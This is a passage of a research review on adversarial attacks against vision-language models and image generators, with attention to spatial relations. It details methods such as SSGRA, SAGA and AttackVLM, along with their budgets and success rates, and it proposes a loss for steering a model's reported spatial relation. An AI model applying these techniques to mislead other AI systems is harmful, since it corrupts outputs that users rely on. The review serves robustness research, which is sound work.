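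 In those tests, *Chain of Attack* (2024) also found the larger models harder to mislead, although it compared only a handful.

The untargeted rates need some caution because visible damage to the photograph may have changed some descriptions. A change of 51 levels is a fifth of the brightness range, which a person would probably notice, and Zini and colleagues report no rates for random noise of the same size.

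The targeted rates may be too low. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but quadrupling the budget did not raise its rate and raised Granite-Vision's by less than five points. This suggests that the optimisation limited the rates more than the budget did. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack, which used a different loss and model, rarely succeeded within 100 steps but usually did after thousands, so fifty steps may be too few to show that a model resists steering.

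### Attacks on the layers in between

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attack the vectors inside the network, from the vision encoder to the language model. Many layers multiply each vector by a matrix of weights, which enlarges it in some directions and shrinks it in others. A singular value decomposition ranks these directions by how much the matrix scales the vector along each, a factor called the singular value.

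Suppose a layer multiplies the first number of a vector by 5 and the second by 0.001. The vector (1, 0) becomes (5, 0), but (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.001) and almost disappears. An attacker who turns a picture's vectors towards (0, 1) can make the layer lose most of their content.

The attack, called SSGRA, measures how far each vector h already lies in the s weakest directions v₁ … vₛ of a layer:

Ψ = average over tokens of Σ (vⱼ · h / ‖h‖)²

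The score ranges from 0 to 1. In the example above, the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.64, because 0.8² of its squared length lies in the weak direction. SSGRA changes the pixels to raise this score at selected layers. A second term, which the attacker can weight or drop, pushes the vectors away from their original values.

The tests covered Gemma 3 (4B), Qwen2.5-VL (7B) and LLaVA-1.5 (7B). They used 100 ImageNet photographs, 1,000 steps and budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255, which are among the smallest in the literature. Common image files store whole brightness levels, so saving the altered picture could erase or distort changes this small. The attack was untargeted, and the tests measured how closely the model's answer to "What is shown in the image?" still resembled its answer for the original photograph.

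On Qwen2.5-VL, SSGRA lowered similarity in meaning (BERTScore) by a further 7.9 to 19.7 per cent relative to the strongest of six rival attacks, and similarity in wording (ROUGE-L) by a further 30.5 to 97.9 per cent. The gains reached 7.5 and 18.9 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, but only 0.8 and 3.1 per cent on Gemma 3. These figures measure SSGRA's advantage over the strongest rival attack, so the small gain on Gemma 3 does not show that it is the most robust of the three models.

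Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues explain the differences by how common very weak directions are in each model. This fits Gemma 3, where 12 per cent of the matrices they examined have a singular value below 0.001. It fits the other two models less well, because the share is 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL and 28 per cent in LLaVA-1.5, yet the gain was larger on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. Another of their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL gives better evidence. When they steered the vectors towards the strongest directions instead, the attack did only minor damage.

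### Attacks on selected regions

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGA, an attack that chooses which parts of the picture to change, and in what order, because under a fixed budget a pixel that has reached its limit can contribute nothing more. SAGA has white-box access only to its surrogates, three CLIP models that supply its gradients. It never uses the weights of the models it is meant to fool.

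SAGA first asks the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to caption the photograph and records its attention map, the weight the model places on each region. Kwak and colleagues found that changes to high-attention regions affected the loss more. SAGA then selects 30 regions, starting with the most heavily weighted part of the picture and widening from there, and runs ten rounds on each, for 300 in total. In every round it raises the similarity between a crop of the region and the target caption.

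The order relies on attention weights always adding up to 1. If an attack lowers one region's weight and leaves the rest of the picture alone, the other regions should gain in proportion to the weights they had. For example, if the main region falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the other regions, which held 0.60 together, share the freed 0.15. A region with a weight of 0.12 then rises to 0.15 and becomes a better place for the next changes. Measured shifts in attention correlated only moderately with this prediction (r = 0.41).

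The experiment used 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255, and a judge model counted an attack as successful if the caption was similar enough to the target text. Success rates ranged from 25 per cent for Gemma-3-4B to 67 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on five open models, and from 35 to 68 per cent on five commercial models. The strongest earlier method, using the same surrogates, reached 18 to 65 per cent on the open models, so choosing the regions added two to seven points on those models.

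SAGA concentrates its changes on parts of the picture, but its target is still a caption for the whole scene. The other attacks so far are also scored on general descriptions or answers. A model that describes a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp gets the object, its colour and its position wrong at once, so these scores cannot show which of the three is easiest to attack.

### Success rates on objects, attributes and relations

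Xu and colleagues tested objects, attributes and spatial relations separately. They generated pairs of pictures that differ in one of these, and used AttackVLM to alter one picture of each pair so that its vector moved towards the other's. The success rates on their three surrogates were as follows:

| Surrogate | Objects | Attributes | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (Mistral version) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 19.0% |
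| Qwen-VL | 50.4% | 47.7% | 14.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 86.4% | 94.3% | 29.0% |

On every surrogate, the targeted attack has its lowest success rate on spatial relations. Models also do worst on this task without an attack. Xu and colleagues tested eight image-to-text models on unaltered pictures, and accuracy ranged from 88 to 100 per cent on objects and from 87 to 100 per cent on attributes, but only from 28 to 57 per cent on spatial relations. For image generators, by contrast, success rates were highest on spatial relations.

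The low success rates on spatial relations are not evidence of robustness. The three rates fall on both sides of 25 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing on the four-way question. If success means giving the target answer, as the stated goal of the object attack implies, the rates do not clearly show that the attack steered the models.

Chance matters little for the open question about objects, so even Qwen-VL's 50.4 per cent must be mostly the work of the attack.

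The attribute rates are harder to interpret, because an attack that only made the colour unrecognisable could leave a model guessing, and a guess would match the wanted yes or no about half the time. Qwen-VL's 47.7 per cent and LLaVA's 60.3 per cent could reflect such guessing. InstructBLIP's 94.3 per cent is too high for guessing, although a model that always answered "yes" regardless of the picture could also score well if most of the target answers were "yes".

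To separate these cases, one could ask each surrogate the same question about the original picture and a copy with random noise. Xu and colleagues list no such comparison beside their success rates.

As with the prompts, the benchmark's test set contains only pictures that had succeeded on a surrogate model: 1,064 for objects, 607 for attributes and 277 for spatial relations. It may therefore include some that the surrogate would have misread even without the optimisation.

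The encoder may also contribute to the weak steering. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier research suggests these models represent a scene like a bag of words, capturing little about its arrangement.

### The missing attack on a single relation

No image attack published since 2025 appears to be designed specifically to make a model report "right of" instead of "left of" while still recognising both objects. Xu and colleagues' spatial test has that aim, but it uses a general method that matches whole pictures. None of the methods described above was designed to change one attribute and preserve everything else.

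The closest image attack is in *VEAttack* (2025), which also targets only the vision encoder. One of its tests used ReCLIP, a system that takes a phrase and finds the object it refers to in a photograph. With a budget of 2/255 and 100 steps, the attack reduced ReCLIP's accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set from 48.2 to 27.1 per cent. *VEAttack* presents this as a disruption of spatial reasoning, but ReCLIP would also fail if it could no longer recognise the objects, and the test does not separate spatial errors from recognition errors.

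Other work changes spatial information in the written instructions or inside the model. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes an attack that replaced the words for a bowl's location in a robot's instructions with looser synonyms. The robot moved to the stove but closed its gripper without grasping anything. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) discusses experiments in which scrambling the position codes inside a vision encoder made the model's left-right answers collapse. Neither paper shows what a small change to the pixels could do.

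The sentence loss could be adapted to fill this gap. For a bird to the left of a vase, the attacker would minimise

L = −log p("right" | "Where is the bird?", x + δ) − μ · log p("a bird and a vase" | "What is in this image?", x + δ)

The first term rewards the wrong relation, and the second, with weight μ, penalises changes that hide the objects. The test should include only pictures for which the model consistently gives the correct relation, even when the researchers mirror the picture or reorder the options. A high success rate would then show that an attacker can change the relation the model reports without hiding the objects. A low rate would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the model's judgement of position is robust or that the optimisation was too weak.

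## Tests without an optimised attack

Ordinary benchmarks measure how accurate models are before any attack. The success rates for spatial attacks on image generators lack this baseline. Some benchmarks also change the input in ways that arise naturally, such as rewording a prompt or blurring a photograph.

### Drawing two objects

GenEval, a common benchmark for image generators, uses short prompts and grades the pictures with an object detector. *DraCo* (2025) lists GenEval scores by task for two older open models, SDXL and LlamaGen.

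| GenEval task | SDXL | LlamaGen |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 71% |
| Two objects | 74% | 34% |
| Counting | 39% | 21% |
| One object with a colour | 85% | 58% |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 23% | 4% |
| One object in a given position relative to another | 15% | 7% |

SDXL scores lowest on position, while LlamaGen scores lowest on giving two objects their own colours. Attributes are easy only when the prompt has a single coloured object, and SDXL's score falls from 85 per cent with one to 23 per cent with two. Missing objects can explain only part of this drop, because SDXL draws both objects for 74 per cent of prompts that name two objects without colours. Most of the other failures must be wrong or swapped colours.

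The position score looks even worse after the same adjustment. If SDXL draws both objects 74 per cent of the time here too, about one in five of those pictures has the requested arrangement (15 ÷ 74). Random placement, with left, right, above and below equally likely, would do about as well.

Newer generators do much better on these prompts. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generators towards the prompt, describes GenEval as substantially saturated, meaning recent models score close to the maximum. The overall score is the average of the six tasks, so a model with a position score as low as SDXL's could not score that high. Much of the old spatial gap has therefore closed for short prompts with two objects, but a saturated benchmark cannot measure how much remains on harder prompts.

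### Three-object layouts

Xu and colleagues set a harder task in a part of MMDT that tests for hallucination, which is output that contradicts the input or the facts. The spatial prompts name three objects and the relations between them, such as a sports ball above a cup, with the cup to the right of a baseball glove and the glove to the left of the ball. Other prompts test objects, attributes and counting.

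| Ordinary prompts, no attack | Objects | Attributes | Counting | Three-object layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 39.7% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 39.5% | 33.6% | 20.5% | 0.8% |
| DALL·E 3 | 43.9% | 49.6% | 37.6% | 2.4% |
| Flux | 56.0% | 32.0% | 40.5% | 2.4% |
| Nova Canvas | 50.0% | 32.8% | 38.1% | 4.8% |

The paper's text reports that every generator scored below 3 per cent on the layouts, but its results list Nova Canvas at 4.8 per cent. From DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3, scores rose by 16 points for attributes and 17 for counting, but by less than two for layouts.

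These scores are too low to come from poor placement alone. If a generator drew all three objects in the example and placed them at random, the ball would be higher than the cup half the time and the glove would be furthest left a third of the time. The whole layout would be right in one picture out of six, or 17 per cent. Missing objects must account for some of the difference. The choice of prompts must also contribute, because Xu and colleagues started with 2,000 candidates per task and kept the 125 on which three surrogate models did worst.

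The same generators do far better with other prompts. In one set, a misleading introduction precedes the request, and DALL·E 3 and Flux each score 24 per cent on relations. In another, the prompts pair objects that rarely or often appear together, and Flux scores 45 per cent. Flux's spatial accuracy ranges from 2.4 to 45 per cent within one benchmark, without any optimised suffix, so a single figure for how well a generator handles spatial relations means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

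DALL·E 3 is also no longer a recent model. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for the limits of current image generators, cites later OpenAI models from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5. The near-zero layout scores are for generators from 2024 and earlier, and the newest ones may do much better.

### Reworded prompts

Xu and colleagues tested natural changes to the prompt by having GPT-3.5 rewrite ordinary prompts in a Shakespearean style or with rare words and sentence structures. For example, "A blue cat and an orange chair" became a verse that begins "In hues of azure, a feline grace doth lie". The table gives accuracy on the full set of 500 prompts per task for the three models they later used to select the hardest prompts.

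| Model and task | Original | Shakespearean | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDalle, relations | 34.0% | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| OpenDalle, attributes | 31.6% | 10.0% | 28.8% |
| Kandinsky, relations | 18.2% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Kandinsky, attributes | 26.4% | 14.6% | 27.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, relations | 10.4% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, attributes | 19.9% | 5.8% | 9.4% |

The attribute prompts in this set cover colours and relative sizes, usually of two objects. With the original wording, OpenDalle scores slightly lower on these prompts than on the relation prompts, which agrees with the GenEval results for two colours.

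Rewording cost relations a larger share of their starting accuracy than attributes on all three models and in both styles. The contrast is clearest for OpenDalle, which lost more than half of its accuracy on relations with rare wording but less than a tenth of its accuracy on attributes. Some of the loss may have come from rewrites that obscured the relation. People checked the sample rewrites that guided GPT-3.5, but the results don't include how often a person could still recover the relation from the finished verse.

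Xu and colleagues then tested other generators on a harder set of prompts, built from rewordings that had made these three models fail. With Shakespearean wording, DALL·E 2 fell from 20.7 to 6.7 per cent on relations and DALL·E 3 from 54.3 to 40.0. Both lost about 14 points, so DALL·E 3's advantage on relations came entirely from its higher starting score. On attributes, DALL·E 3 also lost less, dropping 19 points compared with 29 for DALL·E 2.

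Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, made much smaller changes. They wrote 800 pairs of prompts that are meant to be logically equivalent, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat", and gave them to DALL·E 3 and an open version of Flux. A detector, Florence-2, compared the two pictures in each pair. A pair counted as inconsistent if the pictures differed in their objects, the number of objects or, where the prompts gave positions, the arrangement.

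DALL·E 3's pictures were inconsistent for 71 per cent of pairs and Flux's for 59 per cent. Flux's rate was 21 per cent on simple "and" prompts without positions, but it averaged 63 per cent for vertical arrangements and reached 85 per cent for horizontal ones.

Shen and colleagues do not report how often two pictures from the same prompt would differ. If a generator ignored the positions and put three objects in a row in random order, two of its pictures would have the same order only one time in six, so 83 per cent of pairs would be inconsistent even with identical prompts. For two objects, the figure would be 50 per cent. Much of the measured inconsistency on positions could therefore be ordinary variation between pictures rather than an effect of the rewording.

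Some of the pairs also allow different correct pictures. For example, "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog" is true of a picture with only a cat and of one with both animals. The printed counting template pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which are not equivalent, although the paper gives an equivalent pair elsewhere. The results are good evidence that these generators are unreliable on positions, but weak evidence that changing the word order makes them worse.

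### Errors by the graders

All of these generator scores come from automatic graders, which make mistakes. *EPIC* reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 re-graded 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had marked as failures. It rated 190 of them (84 per cent) as satisfying the prompt, including 29 of the 41 colour failures and some of the position failures.

GPT-5.5 is also a model, so this is disagreement between two graders, not a measured error rate. The audit covered only pictures that the older grader had failed, so it could not find any that grader had wrongly passed. *DynEval* (2026), which proposes a different evaluation method, reports that existing automatic graders often miss failures or score them inconsistently.

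A grader can become a bigger problem over time without changing, for example if it wrongly fails 10 per cent of correct pictures and never passes an incorrect one.

| Invented example, 1,000 pictures | Correct pictures | Recorded score | Recorded failures | Failures that are the grader's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator | 500 | 45.0% | 550 | 50 (9%) |
| Newer generator | 950 | 85.5% | 145 | 95 (66%) |

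Most recorded failures are real for the older generator, but two thirds are mistakes by the grader for the newer one, and even a perfect generator could not score above 90 per cent. New generators may also draw in styles that an old detector handles badly, which would raise its error rate. *EPIC* therefore relies mainly on GenEval 2, a successor designed to deal with this drift. Other papers still use the original GenEval, including *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which grades it with the official detector, Mask2Former.

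The rules for judging an image from a detector's boxes can also be too lenient. In their tests of reworded prompts, Xu and colleagues count a person as under a car if either the top or the bottom edge of the person's box is lower than the same edge of the car's box. If the person's box spans heights 10 to 90 and the car's spans 30 to 60, the person counts as under the car because 10 is lower than 30. If the rule for "above" is the mirror image, the person also counts as above the car because 90 is higher than 60.

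Few comparisons with human judgement exist. Shen and colleagues checked samples of ten flagged pairs and found that about 90 per cent were inconsistent, but they did not check the pairs that Florence-2 had passed. Xu and colleagues found that their grader for written words agreed with people 98 per cent of the time on 100 pictures, but they give no such figure alongside their results for colours and positions. We therefore don't know how often people would disagree with a detector on position alone, and small differences between generators on that task deserve little weight.

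### Reading positions, compared with people

Tests of image-to-text models can avoid much of this problem by taking correct answers from known geometry. For *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real indoor scenes in three dimensions and wrote 1,102 questions about them. The questions cover distances, directions, sizes, object counts, and how the camera moved between two pictures, so they test much more than the ability to tell left from right.

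The researchers then rendered each scene again with nine kinds of damage, including blur, haze, low light, heavy compression and water droplets on the lens. These changes leave the layout intact, so the correct answers stay the same. People answered 900 of the questions for comparison.

| SpaceDG accuracy | Clean pictures | Damaged pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.4% | 59.5% | 20.9 points |
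| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.1% | 56.7% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58.3% | 46.0% | 12.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 44.2% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 46.2% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% | 42.1% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on SpaceDG | 73.2% | 66.1% | 7.1 points |

GPT-5.4 scored 35.1 per cent with no picture, so the useful range runs from about 35 to 80 per cent. On clean pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored roughly 60 per cent of the way up that range and GPT-5.4 about a third. Even the best general model tested in spring 2026 therefore scored well below people on this benchmark.

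People's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 17 points on clean pictures to 3 on damaged ones, and Gemini scores higher than people under haze, motion blur and over-exposure. This is mainly because people's scores drop so much. GPT-5.4's score drops the least of the models in the table, but it had little room to fall, since its score on clean pictures was only 15 points above its score without pictures.

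Newer versions of the open models were not consistently better. Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as the earlier Qwen3-VL-8B on clean pictures (49.3 against 49.1 per cent) and slightly worse on pictures with natural damage (41.7 against 42.1). InternVL3.5-8B improved on InternVL3-8B by 4.2 points on clean pictures but by only 1.3 on damaged ones, so the drop from clean to damaged pictures grew from 2.4 to 5.3 points.

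Training on similar questions had a far larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on nearly a million questions about other rooms, whose pictures included the same kinds of damage. Its accuracy rose by 24 points on both clean and damaged pictures and passed the human score on the damaged ones. The drop in accuracy caused by damage hardly changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 points, so the marked improvement in robustness they describe is only an improvement in accuracy on damaged pictures. InternVL3.5-8B shows the same pattern, with a drop of 5.3 points before training and 5.7 after.

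The training mostly raised the starting level. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark, because the training and test questions share templates and a source of indoor scenes.

### A benchmark where relations are not the hardest task

Models do not always do worst on spatial questions. For the hallucination tests, Xu and colleagues also gave ten image-to-text models ordinary photographs and questions that were difficult for three surrogate models. Eight of the ten models scored higher on relations than on objects or attributes, and all ten scored lowest on attributes. GPT-4o correctly answered 32 per cent of the spatial questions, 14 per cent of the object questions and 8 per cent of the attribute questions.

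The answer format explains much of this reversal, because only the spatial questions are multiple-choice. Some attribute questions, such as how a man posing for a photograph would feel if his snowboard suddenly slid away, also require more than looking at the image. Spatial questions are hard compared with simpler attribute questions, such as whether a bus is red. The claim that spatial reasoning is the hardest of the three abilities therefore holds only for particular sets of questions.

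### Blurred, noisy and restyled photographs

Xu and colleagues also altered photographs without fitting the changes to any model. They applied zoom blur, random noise and pixelation, and used an image-editing model to imitate Van Gogh's style, oil painting and watercolour. Zoom blur did the most harm overall. The table shows its effect on three open models, measured on the full set of questions before the researchers selected the hardest examples.

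| Accuracy without and with zoom blur | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (Mistral version) | 73.8% → 67.5% | 55.3% → 52.3% | 44.8% → 38.5% | 10.3% → 3.8% |
| Qwen-VL | 78.5% → 60.3% | 58.0% → 49.0% | 44.5% → 38.8% | 8.8% → 3.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 72.0% → 65.3% | 25.0% → 22.8% | 20.5% → 20.0% | 4.8% → 3.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude from the harder set that such changes harm counting most and spatial relations least. The counting result is convincing, since LLaVA and Qwen-VL lost more than 60 per cent of their already low accuracy on it. Zhou and colleagues found that damaged pictures reduced performance most on questions about the presence or number of objects, and least on estimates of how far the camera had moved. Small objects can vanish in a blurred picture while the overall layout stays visible.

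The result for relations is less general. InstructBLIP's score barely changed, but it was already below the 25 per cent expected from guessing and had almost no room to fall. LLaVA lost as many points on relations as on objects. In the harder set, the three corruptions lowered Llama-3.2's score on relations by about 19 points, more than on any other task.

Results on that set give some support to the claim that newer models are more robust. Corruption lowered GPT-4V's accuracy on relations from 38.3 to 23.3 per cent and GPT-4o's from 61.7 to 54.2 per cent, so the newer model started higher and lost half as many points. However, each combination of task and corruption had only 40 questions, and GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer questions about badly distorted pictures, with refusals counted as errors.

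Scores like these show how much accuracy an attack could remove, but not how much would remain afterwards. Random noise did not change LLaVA's 73.75 per cent accuracy on objects and lowered InstructBLIP's by less than two points, but AttackVLM succeeded against both models on most of the object pictures it attacked.

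## Studies of model internals: why spatial relations are lost

A model can lose a spatial relation at several points between input and output. The encoder may leave the relation out of its vectors, the training captions may rarely mention it, the language model may fail to use it, or the image generator may misinterpret it. Most of the experiments below change one thing inside a model, such as a set of vectors or attention weights, and check whether the answer or picture changes.

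### Contrastive training and word order

CLIP's encoders can usually pick out the caption "a bird to the left of a vase" from a training batch using only the words "bird" and "vase", because hardly any other caption in the batch mentions both. Word order would matter if the batch also contained "a vase to the left of a bird", but random batches almost never do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a picture has a similarity of 0.90 to its own caption, 0.89 to the reversed caption and 0.30 to an unrelated one. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the correct caption gets a probability of 99.98 per cent against the unrelated caption, so training on that comparison would barely change the model. Against the reversed caption it gets only 54 per cent, and training would widen the gap between the two similarities.

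A text encoder that ignores word order treats each caption as a bag of words. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) tested such an encoder in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small image generators from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, the encoder gave each word a fixed random vector with no information about its place in the prompt. That generator drew the right shapes in 86 per cent of pictures, matched the colours to the shapes in 42 per cent and got the spatial relation right in 21 per cent.

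Guessing would give almost the same figures. A generator that has to guess which colour belongs to which shape is right half the time, which reduces 86 per cent to 43. If it also has to guess which object comes first, the figure halves again. When the researchers added word positions to the random vectors, accuracy on relations rose to 84 per cent.

Real text encoders receive word positions, so they can learn to store word order if training rewards it. Vision encoders have a similar problem with the arrangement of objects in a picture. The What'sUp benchmark (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) includes photographs of the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a cup on, under, left of and right of a table. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on this benchmark. On the photographs with one large and one small object, the model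 named the right relation 60.3 per cent of the time, but it never got all four arrangements of the same objects right. If its errors were independent, it would have got all four right in about 13 per cent of these sets (0.603⁴). This suggests a systematic error, such as hardly ever giving one of the four answers.

LLaVA's score depends on its language model as well as on CLIP. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, tested encoders alone. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, slightly changed the captions of COCO photographs to make them wrong. CLIP failed if it gave the wrong caption a higher similarity to the photograph than the correct caption. In one example, "a bed is sitting on a baby" can outscore the true description of a photograph of a sitting baby.

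For an attempt to count as a full success, the edit also had to be short, the caption could not use shortcuts such as adding "not", and separate language models had to judge that the new caption did not follow from the original. With one attempt per photograph, Llama's captions outscored the correct ones for 28.5 per cent of photographs and met every condition for 6.9 per cent. Ahn and colleagues then trained Llama on its own successful captions and allowed four attempts, which raised the full success rate to 42.1 per cent.

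Captions selected against CLIP also succeeded on other models, at rates of 29.4 per cent on SigLIP, 25.4 per cent on NegCLIP and 19.8 per cent on BLIP. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that was trained further, with reordered captions as wrong answers. When the researchers selected captions against NegCLIP, the rate was 40.8 per cent, almost the same as for CLIP. Training against one kind of altered caption therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could search for others.

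These results show that CLIP's similarity scores are unreliable for small changes in meaning. They are weaker evidence about positions, because Llama could also change objects, actions and attributes.

### Layout in the vision encoder

Experiments on recent image-to-text models indicate that their encoders retain information about position. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked questions such as which colour was to the left of the red square. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to predict an object's place in the row from the vectors of its patches. After training on 90 pictures, the probe was almost always right on 30 new ones. It also labelled background patches "left", "middle" or "right",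 in vertical strips that lined up with the objects.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors on the left of a picture with vectors from the right of a second picture, and vice versa. They chose the second picture so that the colour in each place stayed the same and only the position information changed. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the squares' patches did not reliably change the answer, but replacing those patches together with the strips around them switched the answer to the square on the opposite side. The model therefore relies on position information spread across the background as well as the objects.

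The language model can partly rebuild position information. When the researchers removed this information from the encoder's vectors, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the model's middle layers formed their own record of the order.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports a different intervention, on the row and column numbers that a vision encoder gives each image patch. The researchers mirrored only the column numbers and left the pixels in place. In a grid 24 patches wide, numbered from 0, a patch in column 3 was relabelled as column 20. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave the answer it gives when the picture itself is mirrored on 93 per cent of left-right questions in one benchmark. Mirroring the position numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8 per cent of the left-right answers that had been correct for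 both the original and the mirrored picture.

The 93 per cent figure overstates how precisely the answer follows the column numbers. These questions have two options, so any disturbance that changes an answer reverses it, and moving all the columns by half the grid also changed most answers. Random reorderings are a better test. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the reordering reversed the order of the two objects than when it kept it, which shows that the order itself has an effect.

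If the encoder supplies the layout, the remaining errors may arise when the model matches positions to objects. The correct answer reverses when the question changes from "Where is the cup relative to the plate?" to "Where is the plate relative to the cup?". In 64 to 93 per cent of the errors in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, the model's answer did not reverse. The model may have failed to link the relation to the objects, failed to find one of them, or answered from the position of a single object in the frame.

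Cui and colleagues corrected some errors by strengthening the position signal. They added the probe's directions to every patch vector, without giving the model the objects' locations or the correct answer.

| Accuracy on COCO photographs | No change | Random directions added | Position directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 53% | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 60% | 65% | 82% |

The random directions are an important control because disturbing a wrong answer to a two-way question can make it right by chance. The figures in the table use a strength chosen separately for each picture, which favours the method. However, the gains persisted when the researchers fixed the strength on other data. Weak position signals are therefore a cause of errors in these models.

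These findings are compatible with the bag-of-words account because the two concern different vectors. CLIP's training compares one summary vector per picture with one per caption, while an image-to-text model receives a vector for every patch. The summary vector can lose a spatial arrangement that the patch vectors still encode. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* cites a study of contrastive encoders in which the readout method cancelled directional information that the frozen encoder still contained.

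The result may also depend on the model, because Qwen's vision encoder had further training with the language model and the original LLaVA's did not. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) traces failures in LLaVA and Llama models to a weak vision encoder or to poor integration with the language model. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) attributes part of the problem to very long image vectors, which overwhelm the position signal in the attention calculation. Rescaling the vectors improved spatial answers. The survey *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a remedy that needs more resources, in which developers add a second vision encoder trained to capture fine detail.

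### Training captions

Captions may also give models too few examples of relations. People usually write captions for readers who can see the picture, so they have little reason to mention that a vase is on the right. An encoder or image generator trained on such captions would get many more examples of "bird" and "vase" than of "left of".

If this account is right, an ordinary architecture can learn relations when every caption states one. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this, since their larger generators placed the shapes correctly in more than 80 per cent of pictures. The generators still learned relations last, after colours, shapes and the matching of colours to shapes, so a shortage of examples would probably harm relations most. Zhou and colleagues' 24-point gain from training image-to-text models on spatial questions also suggests that too little training on relations is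 part of the problem for those models.

Neither result isolates the effect of captions on a large model. A direct test would train three copies of a generator on the same pictures, one with the original captions, one with captions rewritten to state positions, and one with captions rewritten to add the same amount of other detail. The third copy is needed because longer captions might help with every task.

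### Attention to the picture

Chen and colleagues examined the language model's attention weights to find out why spatial relations are lost. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens made up about 90 per cent of the input but received only about 10 per cent of the attention when the model produced the first token of its answer.

The imbalance alone did not explain the errors. When the researchers raised attention on all image patches equally, accuracy on the photographs with one large and one small object fell from 60.3 per cent to between 56.7 and 59.1 per cent, depending on the size of the increase.

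Where the attention went mattered more. Chen and colleagues used an object detector to mark the objects in each photograph and measured how well the model's attention overlapped with them. Across pairs of one correctly and one wrongly answered photograph, the correctly answered one had the greater overlap about 95 per cent of the time in the model's 17th layer, compared with 52 per cent in its first. This correlation is strong, but it does not show the direction of causation.

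Their intervention, AdaptVis, changes attention while the model answers and needs no training. It multiplies the attention scores of all image patches by a number α before the scores become weights. If two patches with scores of 2 and 1 share all the attention, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of it when α = 1, 88 and 12 per cent when α = 2, and 62 and 38 per cent when α = 0.5. AdaptVis sharpens attention (α above 1) when the model assigns a high probability to its answer and flattens it (α below 1) when the probability is low, so that other parts of the picture can contribute.

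| Accuracy before and after AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background, one large and one small object | 60.3% → 84.9% | 48.2% → 98.2% |
| Plain background, two small objects | 73.1% → 83.8% | 63.0% → 73.4% |
| COCO photographs, two objects | 58.2% → 59.9% | 41.8% → 47.7% |
| Visual Genome photographs, two objects | 40.8% → 48.1% | 7.3% → 17.2% |

The largest gains are on the simplest pictures. Chen and colleagues tuned the settings on a small sample of each subset and report that the best values vary with the kind of picture and the wording of the question. They also found different attention patterns for familiar relations, such as "left", and unfamiliar ones, such as "in front of". Flattening the attention may help partly by disrupting a bias toward certain answers, which would fit the total failure on sets of four arrangements. The experiment shows that attention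 affects spatial answers, but not that misplaced attention is the original cause of most errors.

*Attention in Space* (2026) examined attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. Across several model families, it found few heads that specialised in spatial tasks. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it.

### How image generators place objects

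An image generator has the opposite task, because it must turn words into positions. Wang and colleagues traced how this works in diffusion transformers, which process an image as a grid of tokens. In the version with random word vectors and word positions, two attention heads did most of the work:

1. At the first denoising step, before any picture exists, one head combines the relation word with the position of each image token. For "above", this produces a gradient that is strongest at the top of the canvas and marks where the first object should go.
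2. A few steps later, another head links the marked area to the word for the shape, and the object forms there.

Disabling the first head for relation words reduced accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 per cent, and disabling the second for object words reduced accuracy on shapes from 90 to 76 per cent. Disabling other heads had little effect, so the evidence for this mechanism is strong within these small models.

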